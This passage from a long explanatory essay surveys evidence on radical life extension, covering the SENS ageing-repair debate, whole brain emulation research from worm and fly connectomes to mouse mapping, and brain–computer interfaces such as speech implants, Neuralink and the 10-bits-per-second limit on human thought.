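| Proteins stuck together, which stiffen tissue | Break the links with drugs |

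In 2005, 28 gerontologists jointly rejected de Grey's programme in *EMBO Reports*, objecting that none of its proposed repairs had ever lengthened the life of any organism. They wrote that the idea of the programme making old people young within our lifetimes was "so far from plausible that it commands no respect at all" among informed scientists. De Grey replied that much of his plan came from fields outside the study of ageing, so gerontologists were not the best judges of it.

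The magazine *Technology Review* then offered $20,000, half of it from de Grey's own foundation, to any molecular biologist who could show that SENS was so wrong as to be "unworthy of learned debate". Five judges, including the geneticist Craig Venter and the roboticist Rodney Brooks, considered three eligible entries and announced in July 2006 that none had succeeded. They found that SENS was a set of mostly untested hypotheses, neither verified nor disproved. The magazine still paid $10,000 for the best entry to Preston Estep and his colleagues, who had called SENS pseudoscience. De Grey answered that they were judging an engineering plan by the standards of pure science.

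Both sides could claim something from this, but the critics had a very hard task in the contest, because a plan can be worth debating and still have almost no chance of working. The analogy with engineering is also weaker than de Grey suggests. Mechanics have full drawings of the car and have replaced every part before, whereas in 2005 nobody had carried out most of his proposed repairs in a mouse.

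Researchers have since made progress on some of the repairs. In 2016 a team at the Mayo Clinic used a genetic technique to remove worn-out "senescent" cells from mice, which then lived about a quarter longer. This meets the gerontologists' original objection for one of the seven repairs. Cyclarity, a company that grew out of de Grey's former foundation, is testing another repair in people, using a drug that removes a toxic form of cholesterol. In the first trial, patients excreted more of this cholesterol as the dose rose, and a second trial was due to start at the end of 2026, according to Inc. Russia. Neither trial can show whether the drug lengthens life.

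### What would change people's minds

De Grey has long argued that a dramatic result in mice that are already old would persuade sceptics. His current organisation, the Longevity Escape Velocity Foundation, defines such a result as an increase of at least a year in both average and maximum lifespan, in a strain that normally lives at least 30 months. Treatment must start no earlier than 18 months of age. The 28 gerontologists complained that there was no lifespan evidence, so a result like that, repeated in independent laboratories, ought to persuade them too.

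No published result comes close to the target. Cano Macip and colleagues' mice gained about ten of the required 52 weeks, although they started treatment much later than the target demands. Mice given rapamycin and trametinib gained more, but they started treatment as young adults. SL-100 would not qualify even if its results were confirmed, because it was tested in fast-ageing mice, which do not show what happens in normal ones. The foundation's first large study, which gave about 1,000 mice up to four treatments, also fell short.

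It is harder to name a result that would change an optimist's mind. If a combination of four repairs fails, de Grey can say that the other three were missing, and if a version of reprogramming fails, the dose may simply have been wrong. A fairer test would be to agree in advance which treatments should work in old mice and by how much, and then count the failures. If a treatment succeeded in mice, sceptics could still reasonably reply that gains have shrunk in longer-lived animals before. The best way to answer them would be to test the same treatment in old monkeys, which would take many years, or in old dogs, which would be quicker.

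## What brain mapping and emulation experiments have shown

Neuroscientists have complete wiring diagrams of a few tiny nervous systems, recordings of activity in some of their neurons, and computer models that reproduce a handful of behaviours. But nobody has yet emulated the brain of any animal, not even a worm with 300 neurons, whereas ageing researchers can already make a mouse live longer.

Uploading a person would take five steps: preserving the brain, scanning it in fine detail, tracing every neuron through the images, working out how each neuron and connection behaves, and running the resulting model on a computer. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest account of progress on each step.

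### How much detail an emulation needs

*Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) distinguishes an emulation, which reproduces a brain's causal workings, from a simulation, which only has to match the brain's outward behaviour. Zanichelli and colleagues give the example of a language model trained on someone's diary. It might write just like the diarist, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it would probably invent one. An emulation of the diarist's brain would either have the memory or report that it was missing.

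Sandberg and Bostrom argue that engineers could emulate a brain without understanding how it produces thought. The engineers would need a list of the brain's parts and connections, and rules for how each part changes from moment to moment. Someone could similarly copy a clock gear by gear without knowing how it keeps time.

It is less clear what counts as a part. Software that emulates an old computer reproduces the contents of its memory and ignores the electronics of its chips, because the electronics make no difference to the programs. Nobody knows which details of a brain are safe to ignore. The main options look roughly like this:

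| Level of detail | What the model tracks in each neuron | Calculations per neuron per millisecond |
|---|---|---|
| Point neuron | One voltage, which triggers a pulse at a threshold | 4 to 40 |
| Ion channels | The voltage and the flows of sodium and potassium that shape each pulse | A few hundred to over 1,000 |
| Compartments | Several linked segments, each with its own channels | About that many for each segment |
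| Atoms | The motion of individual atoms | Too many for even one whole neuron |

The coarser levels need less computing, but they only work if the modeller has correctly judged what to leave out. In the simplest common model, the "leaky integrate-and-fire" neuron, the voltage V follows one equation:

τ × dV/dt = (V_rest − V) + R × I

Incoming current I raises the voltage V, which leaks back towards its resting value V_rest at a speed set by τ. R is the electrical resistance of the cell's membrane. When V reaches a threshold, the neuron fires a pulse and the voltage resets. The model leaves out the neuron's chemistry and branches, and it cannot learn.

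### Preserving a brain

Scanning at the level of synapses, the connections between neurons, destroys the brain, because technicians have to stop it from decaying and then cut it into very thin slices. Robert McIntyre and Gregory Fahy published one of the most promising preservation methods, aldehyde-stabilised cryopreservation, in 2015. They pump glutaraldehyde through the blood vessels, which binds proteins together and fixes them in place within minutes. They then gradually add antifreeze to a high concentration and cool the brain to about −135 °C, where it turns to glass without forming ice crystals. Electron microscope images of rabbit and pig brains treated this way showed well-preserved synapses, and the method won both of the Brain Preservation Foundation's prizes, in 2016 and 2018.

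The method preserves the shapes of neurons, the connections between them and the positions of most proteins. It loses all electrical activity and some of the small molecules and ions dissolved in the cells, and it may change the shape of some proteins. Because the bound proteins can no longer work, the brain can't be biologically revived by any known means. The method would therefore suit someone who hopes to be uploaded, but not someone who wants their original brain revived.

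Organisations that freeze people in the hope of reviving them usually rely on antifreeze without the fixative. Radomski and Vita-More (2026) note in *Extending biostasis to pregnancy* that strong antifreeze is toxic, large organs can crack as they cool unevenly, and brain cells are usually short of oxygen for some time between the patient's death and the start of the procedure. They cite a recent preprint on animal and human brains that reports intact fine structure, along with shrinkage and some damage. Both authors have ties to this field.

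Worms that had learned a behaviour still showed it after researchers cooled them to a glassy state and revived them, which gives some support to the idea that memories can survive being frozen. Vita-More took part in the study, and no independent group has repeated it. If the result is right, a memory does not depend on continuous brain activity. But the worms kept their molecules as well as their wiring, so the experiment can't show that a wiring diagram alone would contain the memory.

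### Scanning and tracing

The thinnest nerve fibres are about 50 nanometres wide, so researchers need images with pixels 10 to 20 nanometres across. Most use electron microscopes. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, twenty of the fastest microscopes, each with 91 beams, would take about four years to image a mouse brain. A human brain is about 2,400 times larger, so imaging one in four years would take 48,000 microscopes. At $0.5 million to $10 million each, they would cost between $24 billion and $480 billion.

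The images would also take up an enormous amount of space. In 2024 a team at Harvard and Google published a scan of about one cubic millimetre of human cortex, which surgeons had removed from a patient with epilepsy. It produced 1.4 petabytes of data, and a whole brain has a volume of about 1.2 million cubic millimetres:

1.4 petabytes × 1.2 million ≈ 1.7 million petabytes = 1.7 zettabytes

Uncompressed images of a whole human brain would fill roughly a tenth of the world's estimated digital storage capacity in 2025. One method compresses such images by up to 128 times without making neurons harder to trace. That would reduce the total to about 13 exabytes, which a few large data centres could hold. But the compressed images might lose some finer detail that later turns out to matter.

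Tracing has been the most expensive step. A nerve fibre one millimetre long can pass through 50,000 images, and a single mistake can join it to the wrong cell. Software does most of the tracing, and people then correct its mistakes, a step called proofreading. In the fruit fly, the human work per neuron fell from 11.2 hours in a 2018 project to 19 minutes in a more recent one. Mouse neurons are larger and more complicated, and proofreading only the nearby branches of one cortical cell's fibre took about 40 hours.

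Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the total cost of mapping a neuron fell from $16,500 in the first worm project, published in 1986, to about $100 in recent work on young zebrafish. The cost has therefore halved roughly every five years. At $100 per neuron, mapping the 86 billion neurons in a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion. Bringing the total down to $10 billion, or about 12 cents per neuron, would take another fifty years at the same pace.

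AI could make the cost fall much faster. The PATHFINDER system made proofreading 84 times faster on high-quality images of mouse brain. Proofreading accounts for over 95% of the cost of some projects. If its share were exactly 95% and other costs stayed the same, the total would fall about 16-fold, as much as it would in twenty years at the old rate. Microscopes would then be a larger expense than proofreaders.

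Expansion microscopy may be a cheaper way to scan brains. Researchers soak tissue in a gel that swells, enlarging the tissue so that an ordinary light microscope can show details that were previously too small. One team used this to map about a thousandth of a cubic millimetre of mouse brain in six and a half hours. That is still several times slower than a 91-beam electron microscope, but the equipment is far cheaper. The method can also label particular proteins, most of which electron microscopes can't identify.

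### The worm

In 1986, John White, Sydney Brenner and colleagues published the first connectome, a map of an animal's neurons and the connections between them. It covered the roundworm *C. elegans* and took 15 years. The team traced the neurons with coloured pens on printed images and combined pieces from several worms. They found about 5,000 chemical synapses and 600 gap junctions, which are direct electrical links between cells.

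Forty years later, nobody has turned this map into a simulated worm that behaves like a real one. The volunteer project OpenWorm, launched in 2011, has produced a worm that can crawl, but in its published version signals travel only from the simulated neurons to the body. A Chinese model from 2024, BAAIWorm, also sends signals from the body back to the neurons, and it zigzags towards food. It includes 136 of the 300 neurons, and its builders set the strengths of the connections by adjusting them until the model's activity resembled recordings from real worms, not by measuring them.

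Davy Deng, a doctoral student at MIT, concludes that a wiring diagram alone does not contain enough information to simulate a brain (McGovern Institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?*). The best evidence is a 2023 experiment in which researchers used light to stimulate neurons one at a time in the head of the worm *C. elegans* and watched how the others responded. Across 23,433 pairs of neurons, the signals often differed from what the wiring predicted. One reason is that worms also use more than 300 neuropeptides, small signalling molecules that can drift between neurons not connected by a synapse.

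Researchers have measured the electrical properties of only a few worm neurons. Up to half of the synaptic connections can differ between worms of the same age and sex, so a model that combines one worm's wiring with another's activity may not match any real worm.

The long failure is strong evidence that the original map was not enough, but weaker evidence about what a larger, better-funded effort could do. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation. The worm may also be harder to emulate than its size suggests, because many of its neurons send graded signals instead of the clear pulses most human neurons use.

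Predicting the worm's brain activity from recordings, without using the wiring, has not solved the problem either. One group trained neural networks on data from 284 worms and could predict activity about 14 seconds (about 20 time steps) ahead. They calculated that predicting about two minutes (180 steps) ahead would take recordings from around 8,400 worms.

### The fly

The fruit fly has about 140,000 neurons, and researchers published the first complete connectome of an adult's brain in 2024. The same year, Philip Shiu and colleagues turned it into a working model with very few assumptions. Each neuron was a leaky integrate-and-fire unit, and the effect of neuron A on neuron B was:

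effect = sign of A × number of synapses from A to B × w

The sign is positive if A's chemical messenger excites other neurons and negative if it inhibits them. Software had predicted the messengers from the microscope images. The team had to fit only one number, w, the strength of a single synapse, which was the same for the whole brain. They set w so that activating the sugar-sensing neurons would make a neuron that extends the fly's mouthparts fire at about 80% of its maximum rate.

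The team then used the model to predict which neurons take part in feeding and in cleaning the antennae, and what switching particular neurons on or off would do. Of the 164 predictions they could compare with experiments on real flies, 91% were correct. One surprising prediction, that a group of taste neurons suppresses feeding, turned out to be right.

This is the best evidence so far that researchers can infer a lot about function from wiring. But feeding and grooming are fairly direct responses that biologists had already studied closely, and the team had fitted w to the feeding circuit. The model's neurons are silent until someone stimulates them, whereas a real fly's brain is always active. The model also leaves out gap junctions, learning and most effects of states such as hunger. Hunger makes a fly prefer cooler places, for example, though it presumably leaves most of the wiring unchanged.

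### Was the virtual fly an upload?

In March 2026, *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly* (Andregg, 2026) announced that the San Francisco company Eon Systems had used Shiu's type of model to control a virtual body in a physics simulator, and described the result as "a real uploaded animal". The model has over 125,000 neurons and 50 million synapses, according to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*.

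Andregg credits the fly with "91% behavior accuracy". Shiu and colleagues had reported the same percentage for their model without a body, so the figure probably describes that earlier test and not the virtual fly's behaviour. In the announcement, the company also acknowledges large gaps. Nobody had scanned the body of the fly that supplied the connectome, so the company could not trace the neurons that drive the fly's muscles. It had to choose brain signals that seem to correspond to certain movements and connect them to a body from another project. The virtual fly also can't form long-term memories.

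Several people who want brain emulation to succeed rejected the word "uploaded". According to Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?*, Kenneth Hayworth, president of the Brain Preservation Foundation and an adviser to Eon, said he had warned the company not to claim an upload without very good evidence. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* asks how the model could control a body without the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord, and whether it showed the activity that tracks a real fly's heading. Carboncopies' *The risk of "Science by Press Release" in the brain emulation community* calls for agreed tests of success. Two days after the announcement, Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) described the fly as "very much a work-in-progress".

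The critics are right that a video of a fly walking and grooming is poor evidence of emulation, because a model can move realistically without containing a fly's brain. The virtual fly in Janelia's *Artificial intelligence brings a virtual fly to life* walks and flies convincingly, but it runs on an artificial neural network that learned to imitate recordings of real flies. Eon's model does use real wiring, so it may crudely emulate a few pathways.

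A better test would be whether an emulation reproduces traits peculiar to one animal. Even genetically identical flies differ in lasting habits, such as a tendency to turn left. Researchers could record a fly's habits, scan its brain, and check whether the emulation has the same habits. They could also train a fly to avoid a smell before scanning its brain, then check whether the emulation avoids it too. Anyone hoping to upload a person would want at least this much evidence, but no emulation has passed such a test.

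### The mouse and the human brain

In 2025 the MICrONS consortium published the largest study of both the wiring and the activity of neurons in a mammal. The researchers recorded about 75,000 neurons in the visual cortex of a living mouse over six days, then scanned a cubic millimetre of the same tissue. The cube contains about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses, but by January 2025 people had proofread only about 1,700 of the neurons' outgoing fibres. Many fibres in the cube begin or end outside it, so anyone modelling the cube would have to make up much of its input.

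A separate team trained an artificial neural network on recordings of neural activity in mice watching films, and the network predicted how individual neurons would respond to new films. The model is useful for studying vision, but it is a simulation rather than an emulation because the team based it on the neurons' activity, not their wiring.

The gap between mapping brains and recording them grows with the size of the animal:

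| Animal | Neurons | Wiring map | Neurons recorded at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | 300 | Complete, for several worms | About half |
| Young zebrafish | 100,000 | Whole brain scanned, proofreading unfinished in 2025 | About 80%, roughly once a second |
| Fruit fly | 140,000 | Complete | Whole brain, but not cell by cell |
| Mouse | 70 million | 0.2% of the brain | About 1% |
| Human | 86 billion | Less than 0.0001% of the brain | About 100 neurons with one probe |

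Mapping a larger brain mostly takes more machines and more time, since preserved tissue can be imaged slowly. But recording neural activity requires a living animal, and light scatters too much in brain tissue to show single cells more than about 1.5 millimetres deep. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore expect that anyone emulating a mouse or human brain will have to infer most of its activity from its structure.

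### Is structure enough?

Two brains identical down to the last atom would respond in the same way, apart from random noise. Experts disagree about how much of that detail a scan must capture to produce a working emulation. Andregg thinks the virtual fly shows how much information the wiring alone contains, whereas Deng wants to add the chemistry of each connection and recordings of the whole animal behaving. Jeffrey Brown, another doctoral student quoted by the McGovern Institute, says there is no scientific consensus on what would be good enough.

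A model of the fly's visual system offers some support for inferring how neurons behave from the brain's structure. Researchers took the wiring of about 45,000 neurons and trained the model to detect motion in films, letting it learn the properties of each cell type. Many of the simulated cells ended up behaving like the real ones, and the model did much worse when the researchers altered the wiring or swapped excitation and inhibition. But they already knew that this part of the brain detects motion, so they knew what to train the model to do. Ila Fiete, a neuroscientist at MIT, points out that nobody knows what most circuits do, so it isn't clear that this approach would work for a whole brain.

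Brain maps may need to include molecules because an electron microscope image leaves out much of what determines how a neuron behaves. The same chemical messenger can excite one cell and inhibit another, depending on their receptors, and a neuron's mix of ion channels affects whether it fires steadily or in bursts. A preserved brain might still contain this information, because many of these proteins stay in place. Researchers using expansion microscopy have labelled more than 20 proteins in a single piece of mouse brain. Another team trained software that accurately predicted the locations of certain synaptic proteins from the shapes in an image alone, in tissue that was not part of its training data. If this also worked for receptors and ion channels, a brain's structure would reveal more about how its neurons behave than it now seems to.

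Uploading would face a much more serious problem if it required live recordings from the same brain. Even very long recordings may not be enough, because many different combinations of cell properties can produce the same activity. To tell them apart, researchers have to stimulate one neuron and measure the effect on others. A connectome makes this much easier by showing which neurons are connected. A fly's brain has about 20 billion possible pairs of neurons, but only about 0.01% of them share a synapse, which leaves around two million to test. No comparable experiment is possible in people, where a probe inserted during surgery records for perhaps 20 minutes. If every upload needed such data, no known technology could upload a person, and it would be too late to collect the data from brains already in storage.

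Zanichelli and colleagues propose a way around this. Researchers would measure everything in small animals, learn how structure and molecules determine each cell's behaviour, and then apply those rules to scans of larger brains. Some of the rules for human cells could come from tissue that surgeons remove during operations, which researchers can keep alive and test for a while. This would work if neurons and synapses that look alike in a detailed scan also behave alike, which nobody has established.

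An experiment with zebrafish could soon help show how well a brain's structure predicts its activity. Researchers recorded more than 70,000 neurons in one young fish for two hours while it responded to moving patterns and flashes of light, and then scanned its brain. In September 2025 Zanichelli and colleagues expected the connectome, a map of the brain's wiring, within about a year. Other scientists could then try to predict the recordings from the wiring. Success would be strong evidence that structure is enough to predict much of the brain activity of a small vertebrate, though two hours of recordings would provide little evidence about long-term memory. Failure would be harder to interpret, because the predictions might have needed information about molecules that a better scan could show.

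### What more intelligence could change

Superintelligence would probably help most with scanning, tracing and modelling, since these are engineering problems and people are already making progress on them. Computing power may be the smallest obstacle. In 2023 a Chinese team used 14,012 graphics chips to run a model with 86 billion simple neurons, and it ran about 65 to 120 times slower than a real brain. The team based the model's connections on MRI and other low-resolution scans, so the network was the size of a human brain but did not copy any particular person's brain.

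Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a model of a mouse brain would need 15 to 30 kilobytes of memory per neuron. At the same rate, a model of a human brain would need 1.3 to 2.6 petabytes, which would fit on 4,500 to 9,000 of the best graphics chips available in 2025. The largest AI data centres have many more chips than that. A model with more detail in each neuron could need far more memory, so the estimate depends on which details matter.

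More intelligence could also speed up the search for those details. Experiments on worms and flies take days or weeks, so researchers could run many rounds in a few years, unlike with trials of ageing treatments. A superintelligence might design better sensors, choose more informative experiments and find patterns that people have missed. Recording every neuron in a living human brain would be harder, because the obstacles include the physics of light and the damage that probes cause.

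A superintelligence could not change what the experiments would find. If memories depend only on wiring and on proteins that stay in place, a brain preserved with glutaraldehyde still contains them, and the person loses nothing by waiting a century for better scanners. But if memories depend on something that the chemicals destroy and that nothing else in the brain records, no later intelligence could recover them. New preservation methods might then help future patients, but someone who is already dying would have to choose a method before anyone knew whether glutaraldehyde preserves memories.

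An emulation also needs to change as it runs so that it can learn. Without rules for how synapses strengthen, weaken, appear and disappear, the woman's emulation might greet her husband by name and describe their wedding, but form no lasting memory of his visit. Researchers might learn these rules from other brains, since the rules are probably similar from person to person, but researchers still can't reliably track such changes across a living brain.

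## What brain–computer interfaces show about merging with AI

Merging with AI avoids one of the hardest parts of emulation, working out the rules by which the brain learns, because the living brain keeps learning on its own. Surgeons have already connected dozens of people's brains to computers. Whether that makes merging the closest of the three transformations depends on what people mean by "merging".

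### Three things called merging

In the loosest sense, people merge with AI by relying on it through ordinary devices, as an architect does when she checks every decision with a chatbot. Altman partly meant this when he wrote that the merge had already begun with phones.

Elon Musk wants a high-bandwidth implant, one that carries a lot of information per second. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, quote him as saying that the long-term purpose of his company Neuralink is to let people be "symbiotic with AI". Sam Altman now has a similar aim. According to UNIAN's *Творець ChatGPT зайнявся розробкою технології об'єднання мозку людини з ШІ*, he co-founded a company called Merge Labs and would like to think a question and have ChatGPT answer it, though he would not have anything implanted in his own head.

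In the strictest sense, merging with AI means that artificial parts do some of the brain's own work. They might replace existing functions, as in Schneider's thought experiment about microchips, or add new ones, as Kurzweil expects once nanorobots link the brain to the cloud. The closest widely used device is the cochlear implant, which lets deaf people hear by sending electrical signals to the auditory nerve, but it replaces part of the ear's function rather than any of the brain's.

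A fast implant could turn out to be just a quicker way to operate a computer, like a better keyboard. A brain and an AI would clearly work as one mind only if artificial parts took part in the person's thinking. Almost all the evidence from people is about implants used to operate computers.

### The best results so far

The best speech result comes from a 45-year-old man with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling the muscles. *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues, 2026) reports that surgeons placed 256 electrodes in the part of his brain that controls speech. When he tries to speak, software works out which sounds he is attempting and picks the most likely words from a vocabulary of 125,000. He used the system at home for more than 3,800 hours over nearly two years, kept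 a full-time job, and produced almost two million words at an average of 56 per minute.

The man rated 92% of his sentences as at least mostly correct, including those he had fixed himself, but only 53% came out perfectly the first time. In tests where he read sentences from a screen, accuracy passed 99% when he tried to speak aloud, at about 31 words per minute. When he only mouthed the words, he reached 50 words per minute, but accuracy fell to 96.5%. Accuracy has improved quickly. In 2023, the implant in *A high-performance speech neuroprosthesis* decoded 62 words per minute but got nearly a quarter of them wrong.

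Other implants decode attempted finger movements. Brown University's *Brain computer interface enables rapid communication for two people with paralysis* (2026) describes one that needed as few as 30 sentences of practice. The faster of its two users typed 22 words per minute with 1.6% of words wrong. That user had a spinal injury and could still speak, according to Scientific American's *Brain implant allows people who are paralyzed to type using their thoughts*, while the slower user had ALS.

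Neuralink has the most patients. It implanted its first device in January 2024 and had more than 30 participants by 25 November 2026. That day, it announced that the US regulator had allowed its first pivotal trial, the kind a company runs to support an application for approval. The trial will test whether people with ALS can use the implant to control digital devices and whether it stays safe and reliable, according to Engadget's *Neuralink receives FDA approval for 'pivotal' brain implant trial in ALS patients* (2026). The company has not said how many people will take part. Silverman notes in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* (2026) that the device is still experimental.

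Neuralink reports that some participants have typed up to 40 words per minute by imagining movements of their ten fingers, and that several can move a cursor as fast as an able-bodied person with a mouse (Tesla Mag's *Neuralink* (2026)). A separate trial, VOICE, aims to reach 140 words per minute by decoding speech (Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026)).

A 2025 review, *Invasive Brain–Computer Interface for Communication*, found just 15 studies of electrodes placed inside the cortex, covering 29 cases. Nearly all the users were paralysed, so the results show how much of a lost ability an implant can restore. Nobody has shown that an implant lets a healthy person communicate faster than by talking.

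The devices also mostly read signals out of the brain. Someone who uses one to ask a chatbot a question still reads the answer on a screen. For the answer to arrive like a thought, a device would have to write signals to the brain, and devices that do this have a mixed record. Cochlear implants carry about 10 bits of speech information per second, enough to follow a conversation, according to *What limits the performance of current invasive brain machine interfaces?* (2014). But Zheng and Meister report that everyone who received an electrode implant in the eye remained legally blind, and that the main companies behind these implants have closed, leaving patients with abandoned hardware in their eyes.

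### Without electrodes in the brain

Merge Labs wants to build brain–computer interfaces without electrodes. It plans to connect with neurons using molecules and to send and receive signals by ultrasound, without putting anything into brain tissue (Live Forever Club's *Merge Labs* (2026)). The company raised $252 million in its first funding round, partly from OpenAI, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI invests in Merge Labs, a brain-computer interface startup*. OpenAI's *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026) describes brain–computer interfaces as a natural way for anyone to interact with AI.

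Ultrasound can detect brain activity because active neurons receive more blood, and moving blood cells scatter the sound. But blood flow responds slowly, so it is a poor basis for a fast connection. Avvenire's *Ecografie e ultrasuoni* (2026) also predicts that Merge Labs will put hardware under the skull, since bone distorts the sound, and that solid results are more than a decade away.

Two other companies are trying to leave the skull intact. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘The pieces are finally in place’* that Bridge Neurotech raised $13.5 million in October for an ultrasound device that needs no surgery. Aleph's *Ultrasound imaging of the brain* (2026) shows an image, taken through the skull, that the company believes is the most detailed yet of the blood vessels in a living human brain. Aleph argues that even 1,000 electrodes capture at most 0.001% of the brain, while thoughts are spread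 throughout it. The point about coverage is fair, but imaging blood vessels is still far from decoding thoughts.

Existing non-surgical devices are slow. In *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse* (2026), people using one of them pointed at targets at 0.3 to 0.5 bits per second, compared with about 5 or 6 with a mouse. (Neuralink puts a mouse at 8 to 10, so figures from different tests are only roughly comparable.)

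Neuralink has also considered a biological approach. A patent it received in November 2026 describes growing neurons outside the body and laying them on the surface of the brain, where they would grow into it. A camera or electrodes would read the new neurons, and light would write to them, according to Inside BCI's *Neuralink is granted a US patent on a brain interface* (2026). This might displace less tissue than pushing wires into the brain, but a patent doesn't show that the method works.

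### Ten bits per second

Musk's case for implants is that people have "a bandwidth problem" because their fingers are too slow to keep up with their minds. Zheng and Meister, two neuroscientists at the California Institute of Technology, think the mind is about as slow as the fingers. They reviewed measurements of human performance going back most of a century and concluded that people take in, think about and act on information at roughly 10 bits per second, equivalent to one choice among about 1,000 options every second. The senses collect about a billion bits per second.

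To measure typing this way, one counts how much each letter tells a reader who could not have guessed it. English is so predictable that a character carries only about one bit. Someone who writes 60 words per minute produces one word per second, and a word takes about six characters including the space:

1 word per second × 6 characters × 1 bit = 6 bits per second

Dividing words per minute by ten therefore gives the rate in bits per second:

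| | Words per minute | Bits per second |
|---|---|---|
| Brown University's typing implant, faster user | 22 | 2.2 |
| Neuralink typing, best users | 40 | 4 |
| Card and colleagues' speech implant, average at home | 56 | 5.6 |
| Advanced typist | 120 | 12 |
| Neuralink's target for speech | 140 | 14 |
| Natural conversation | 160 | 16 |

Zheng and Meister don't count the space between words, so their typist produces exactly 10 bits per second. Neuralink's target would bring a paralysed person close to the speed of ordinary conversation, which would be wonderful for the patient, but a healthy person can already talk that fast.

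Zheng and Meister use blindfolded Rubik's cube solving to argue that people take in information slowly even when they hardly move. A record-holder studied the cube for about 5.5 seconds before putting on the blindfold. Identifying one arrangement among all the possible ones takes 65 bits, so he absorbed about 12 bits per second. They predict that Musk's brain would communicate with a computer at about 10 bits per second, so he could use a telephone instead. Tony Zador, a neuroscientist who was not involved in the work, told Scientific American that perhaps "no amount of neural engineering" could get past the limit.

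### Could an implant get past the limit?

The figure of 10 bits per second is rough. Zheng and Meister's list runs from about 5 for memorising binary digits to as many as 50 for recognising objects, and *Information Rate in Humans during Visuomotor Tracking* (2021) found that the rate rises as a task gets harder. But a limit of 50 would be nearly as hard to reconcile with Musk's prediction, reported in Popular Science's *39% of electrodes work after second ‘successful’ human Neuralink implant*, that implants will beat existing records by "orders of magnitude".

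The estimate also leaves out much of what the brain does. The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei told Zimmer (2024) that counting the unconscious control of standing and walking would give a far higher rate, though he accepts the estimate for conscious tasks. Matt Angle of Paradromics, which makes implants and so has an interest in the answer, calculates in *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces* that even a crude description of a person's changing posture takes about 465 bits per second. He imagines a game in which a player throws a basketball into the left hoop for a picture of a cat and the right hoop for a dog. Each picture calls for a one-bit decision, but throwing the ball involves far more than saying "left".

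Angle also points out that an implant has to record much more than it outputs, just as a speed camera needs a sharp photograph to read the few characters on a number plate. These are good reasons to build better implants for people who want to see or move again, but they aren't evidence that implants would make anyone think faster.

Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, notes that all the measurements come from people using their natural bodies, so nobody knows whether a faster stream of plans or meanings exists inside the brain. But Jiang doubts that reading such a stream would speed up communication much, because people have to decide which of their thoughts they mean. An implant might pick up a word that someone considered and rejected, or send both "I'm fine" and "I'm furious" while a man is still choosing between them.

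The estimate that a whole person acts at about 10 bits per second matters least for merging in the strictest sense, because parts of the brain exchange information much faster than that. Zheng and Meister estimate that a single neuron in the cortex also transmits about 10 bits per second, so an artificial part connected to a million neurons might exchange ten million bits per second with the brain, even if the person still typed at 10. The estimate therefore does not rule out a real merger, but that would need a device that can take part in thinking, and no existing implant does that.

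### Would merging be worth it?

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made a related objection in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. The eyes already send the brain millions of bits per second, and a large part of the brain is devoted to making sense of them. Sending more data would not help people think or learn faster unless the rest of the brain could process it. Bostrom argued that upgrading enough of the brain to do so would amount to building an artificial mind.

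Jiang thinks the usual hope for implants, that they could write in finished knowledge instead of raw data, is unrealistic for physical skills. A pianist's brain activity fits that pianist's hands, muscles and years of practice, so copying it into someone else's brain would not enable them to play. Stimulation might still speed up learning. Jiang leaves open whether a device could write facts or abstract ideas, the kind of knowledge an engineer would want.

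Surgery is another obstacle. In Neuralink's first patient, the threads that carry the electrodes pulled back from the brain, and only 10% to 15% of the electrodes still worked. Popular Science reported that 39% worked in the second patient. Neuralink says that after it made changes, signals improved in 18 of the next 20 participants, and that its device has caused no serious harm. Becker's Hospital Review reported that Musk planned to make the operation almost entirely automatic in 2026 and to pass the threads through the brain's outer membrane without removing it.

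Card and colleagues' electrodes were still working well after nearly two years, but a healthy 30-year-old would want them to last for decades or be easy to replace. A paralysed man who gets his voice back has a good reason to accept the risk, but someone who can already talk to a chatbot has much less to gain. UNIAN reports that Neuralink nevertheless plans to start implanting healthy people by 2030.

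Even a safe implant might not keep people relevant. Zheng and Meister expect machines to work at thousands of bits per second and advise people to stay out of their way. If an AI made decisions at 1,000 bits per second and its human partner at 10, the human would contribute about 1% of their combined rate, and a superintelligence could be far faster.

One answer is that the human's share could be small and still be the part that matters. The owner of a large company makes very few of its decisions but can choose its aims and dismiss its managers, and 10 bits per second is enough to reject a plan. However, an owner and a company are not one mind, and a person could give an AI the same orders without a brain implant. The person would also have to understand each plan before approving it. If the AI produced plans a hundred times faster than the person could check them, the person would have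 to slow it down or approve most of them unread.

### When would anyone have merged?

Merging with AI is the hardest of the three transformations to forecast because nobody has agreed what would count as merging. By contrast, a birth certificate can help show whether someone has reached 150, and researchers could test whether an emulated fly has the habits of the original. In Imagining the Digital Future's collection of expert predictions for 2040, the futurist Dennis Bushnell expects that people may become cyborgs "as we merge with machines", and the computer scientist Jaak Tepandi expects a "human/AI symbiosis" to be emerging. Neither gives a test for whether his prediction has come true, and both already have if using a chatbot on a phone counts.

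Counting implants, comparing them with ordinary speech, or measuring how much people depend on them would not show whether people are merging with AI. A million people could have implants that only let them control a cursor. Whether an implant outperforms speech is easy to measure, but an implant that does could still be just a very fast keyboard, which is not part of its owner's mind. The man with ALS has used his system for up to 19 hours at a stretch and would lose his main way of talking without it, but many people depend on pacemakers without merging with AI.

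The most natural test of merging is whether people can tell their own thoughts from the machine's. Software already helps choose the words in the man's sentences. When he corrected a sentence, he changed about one word in eight, so he could still tell what he had meant from what the software had guessed. If the software improved until he never needed to correct it, the two might have merged, or the software might only have become very good at taking dictation. Integrated information theory would in principle give a definite answer, though only to people who accept it, but nobody can measure Φ for a whole human brain.

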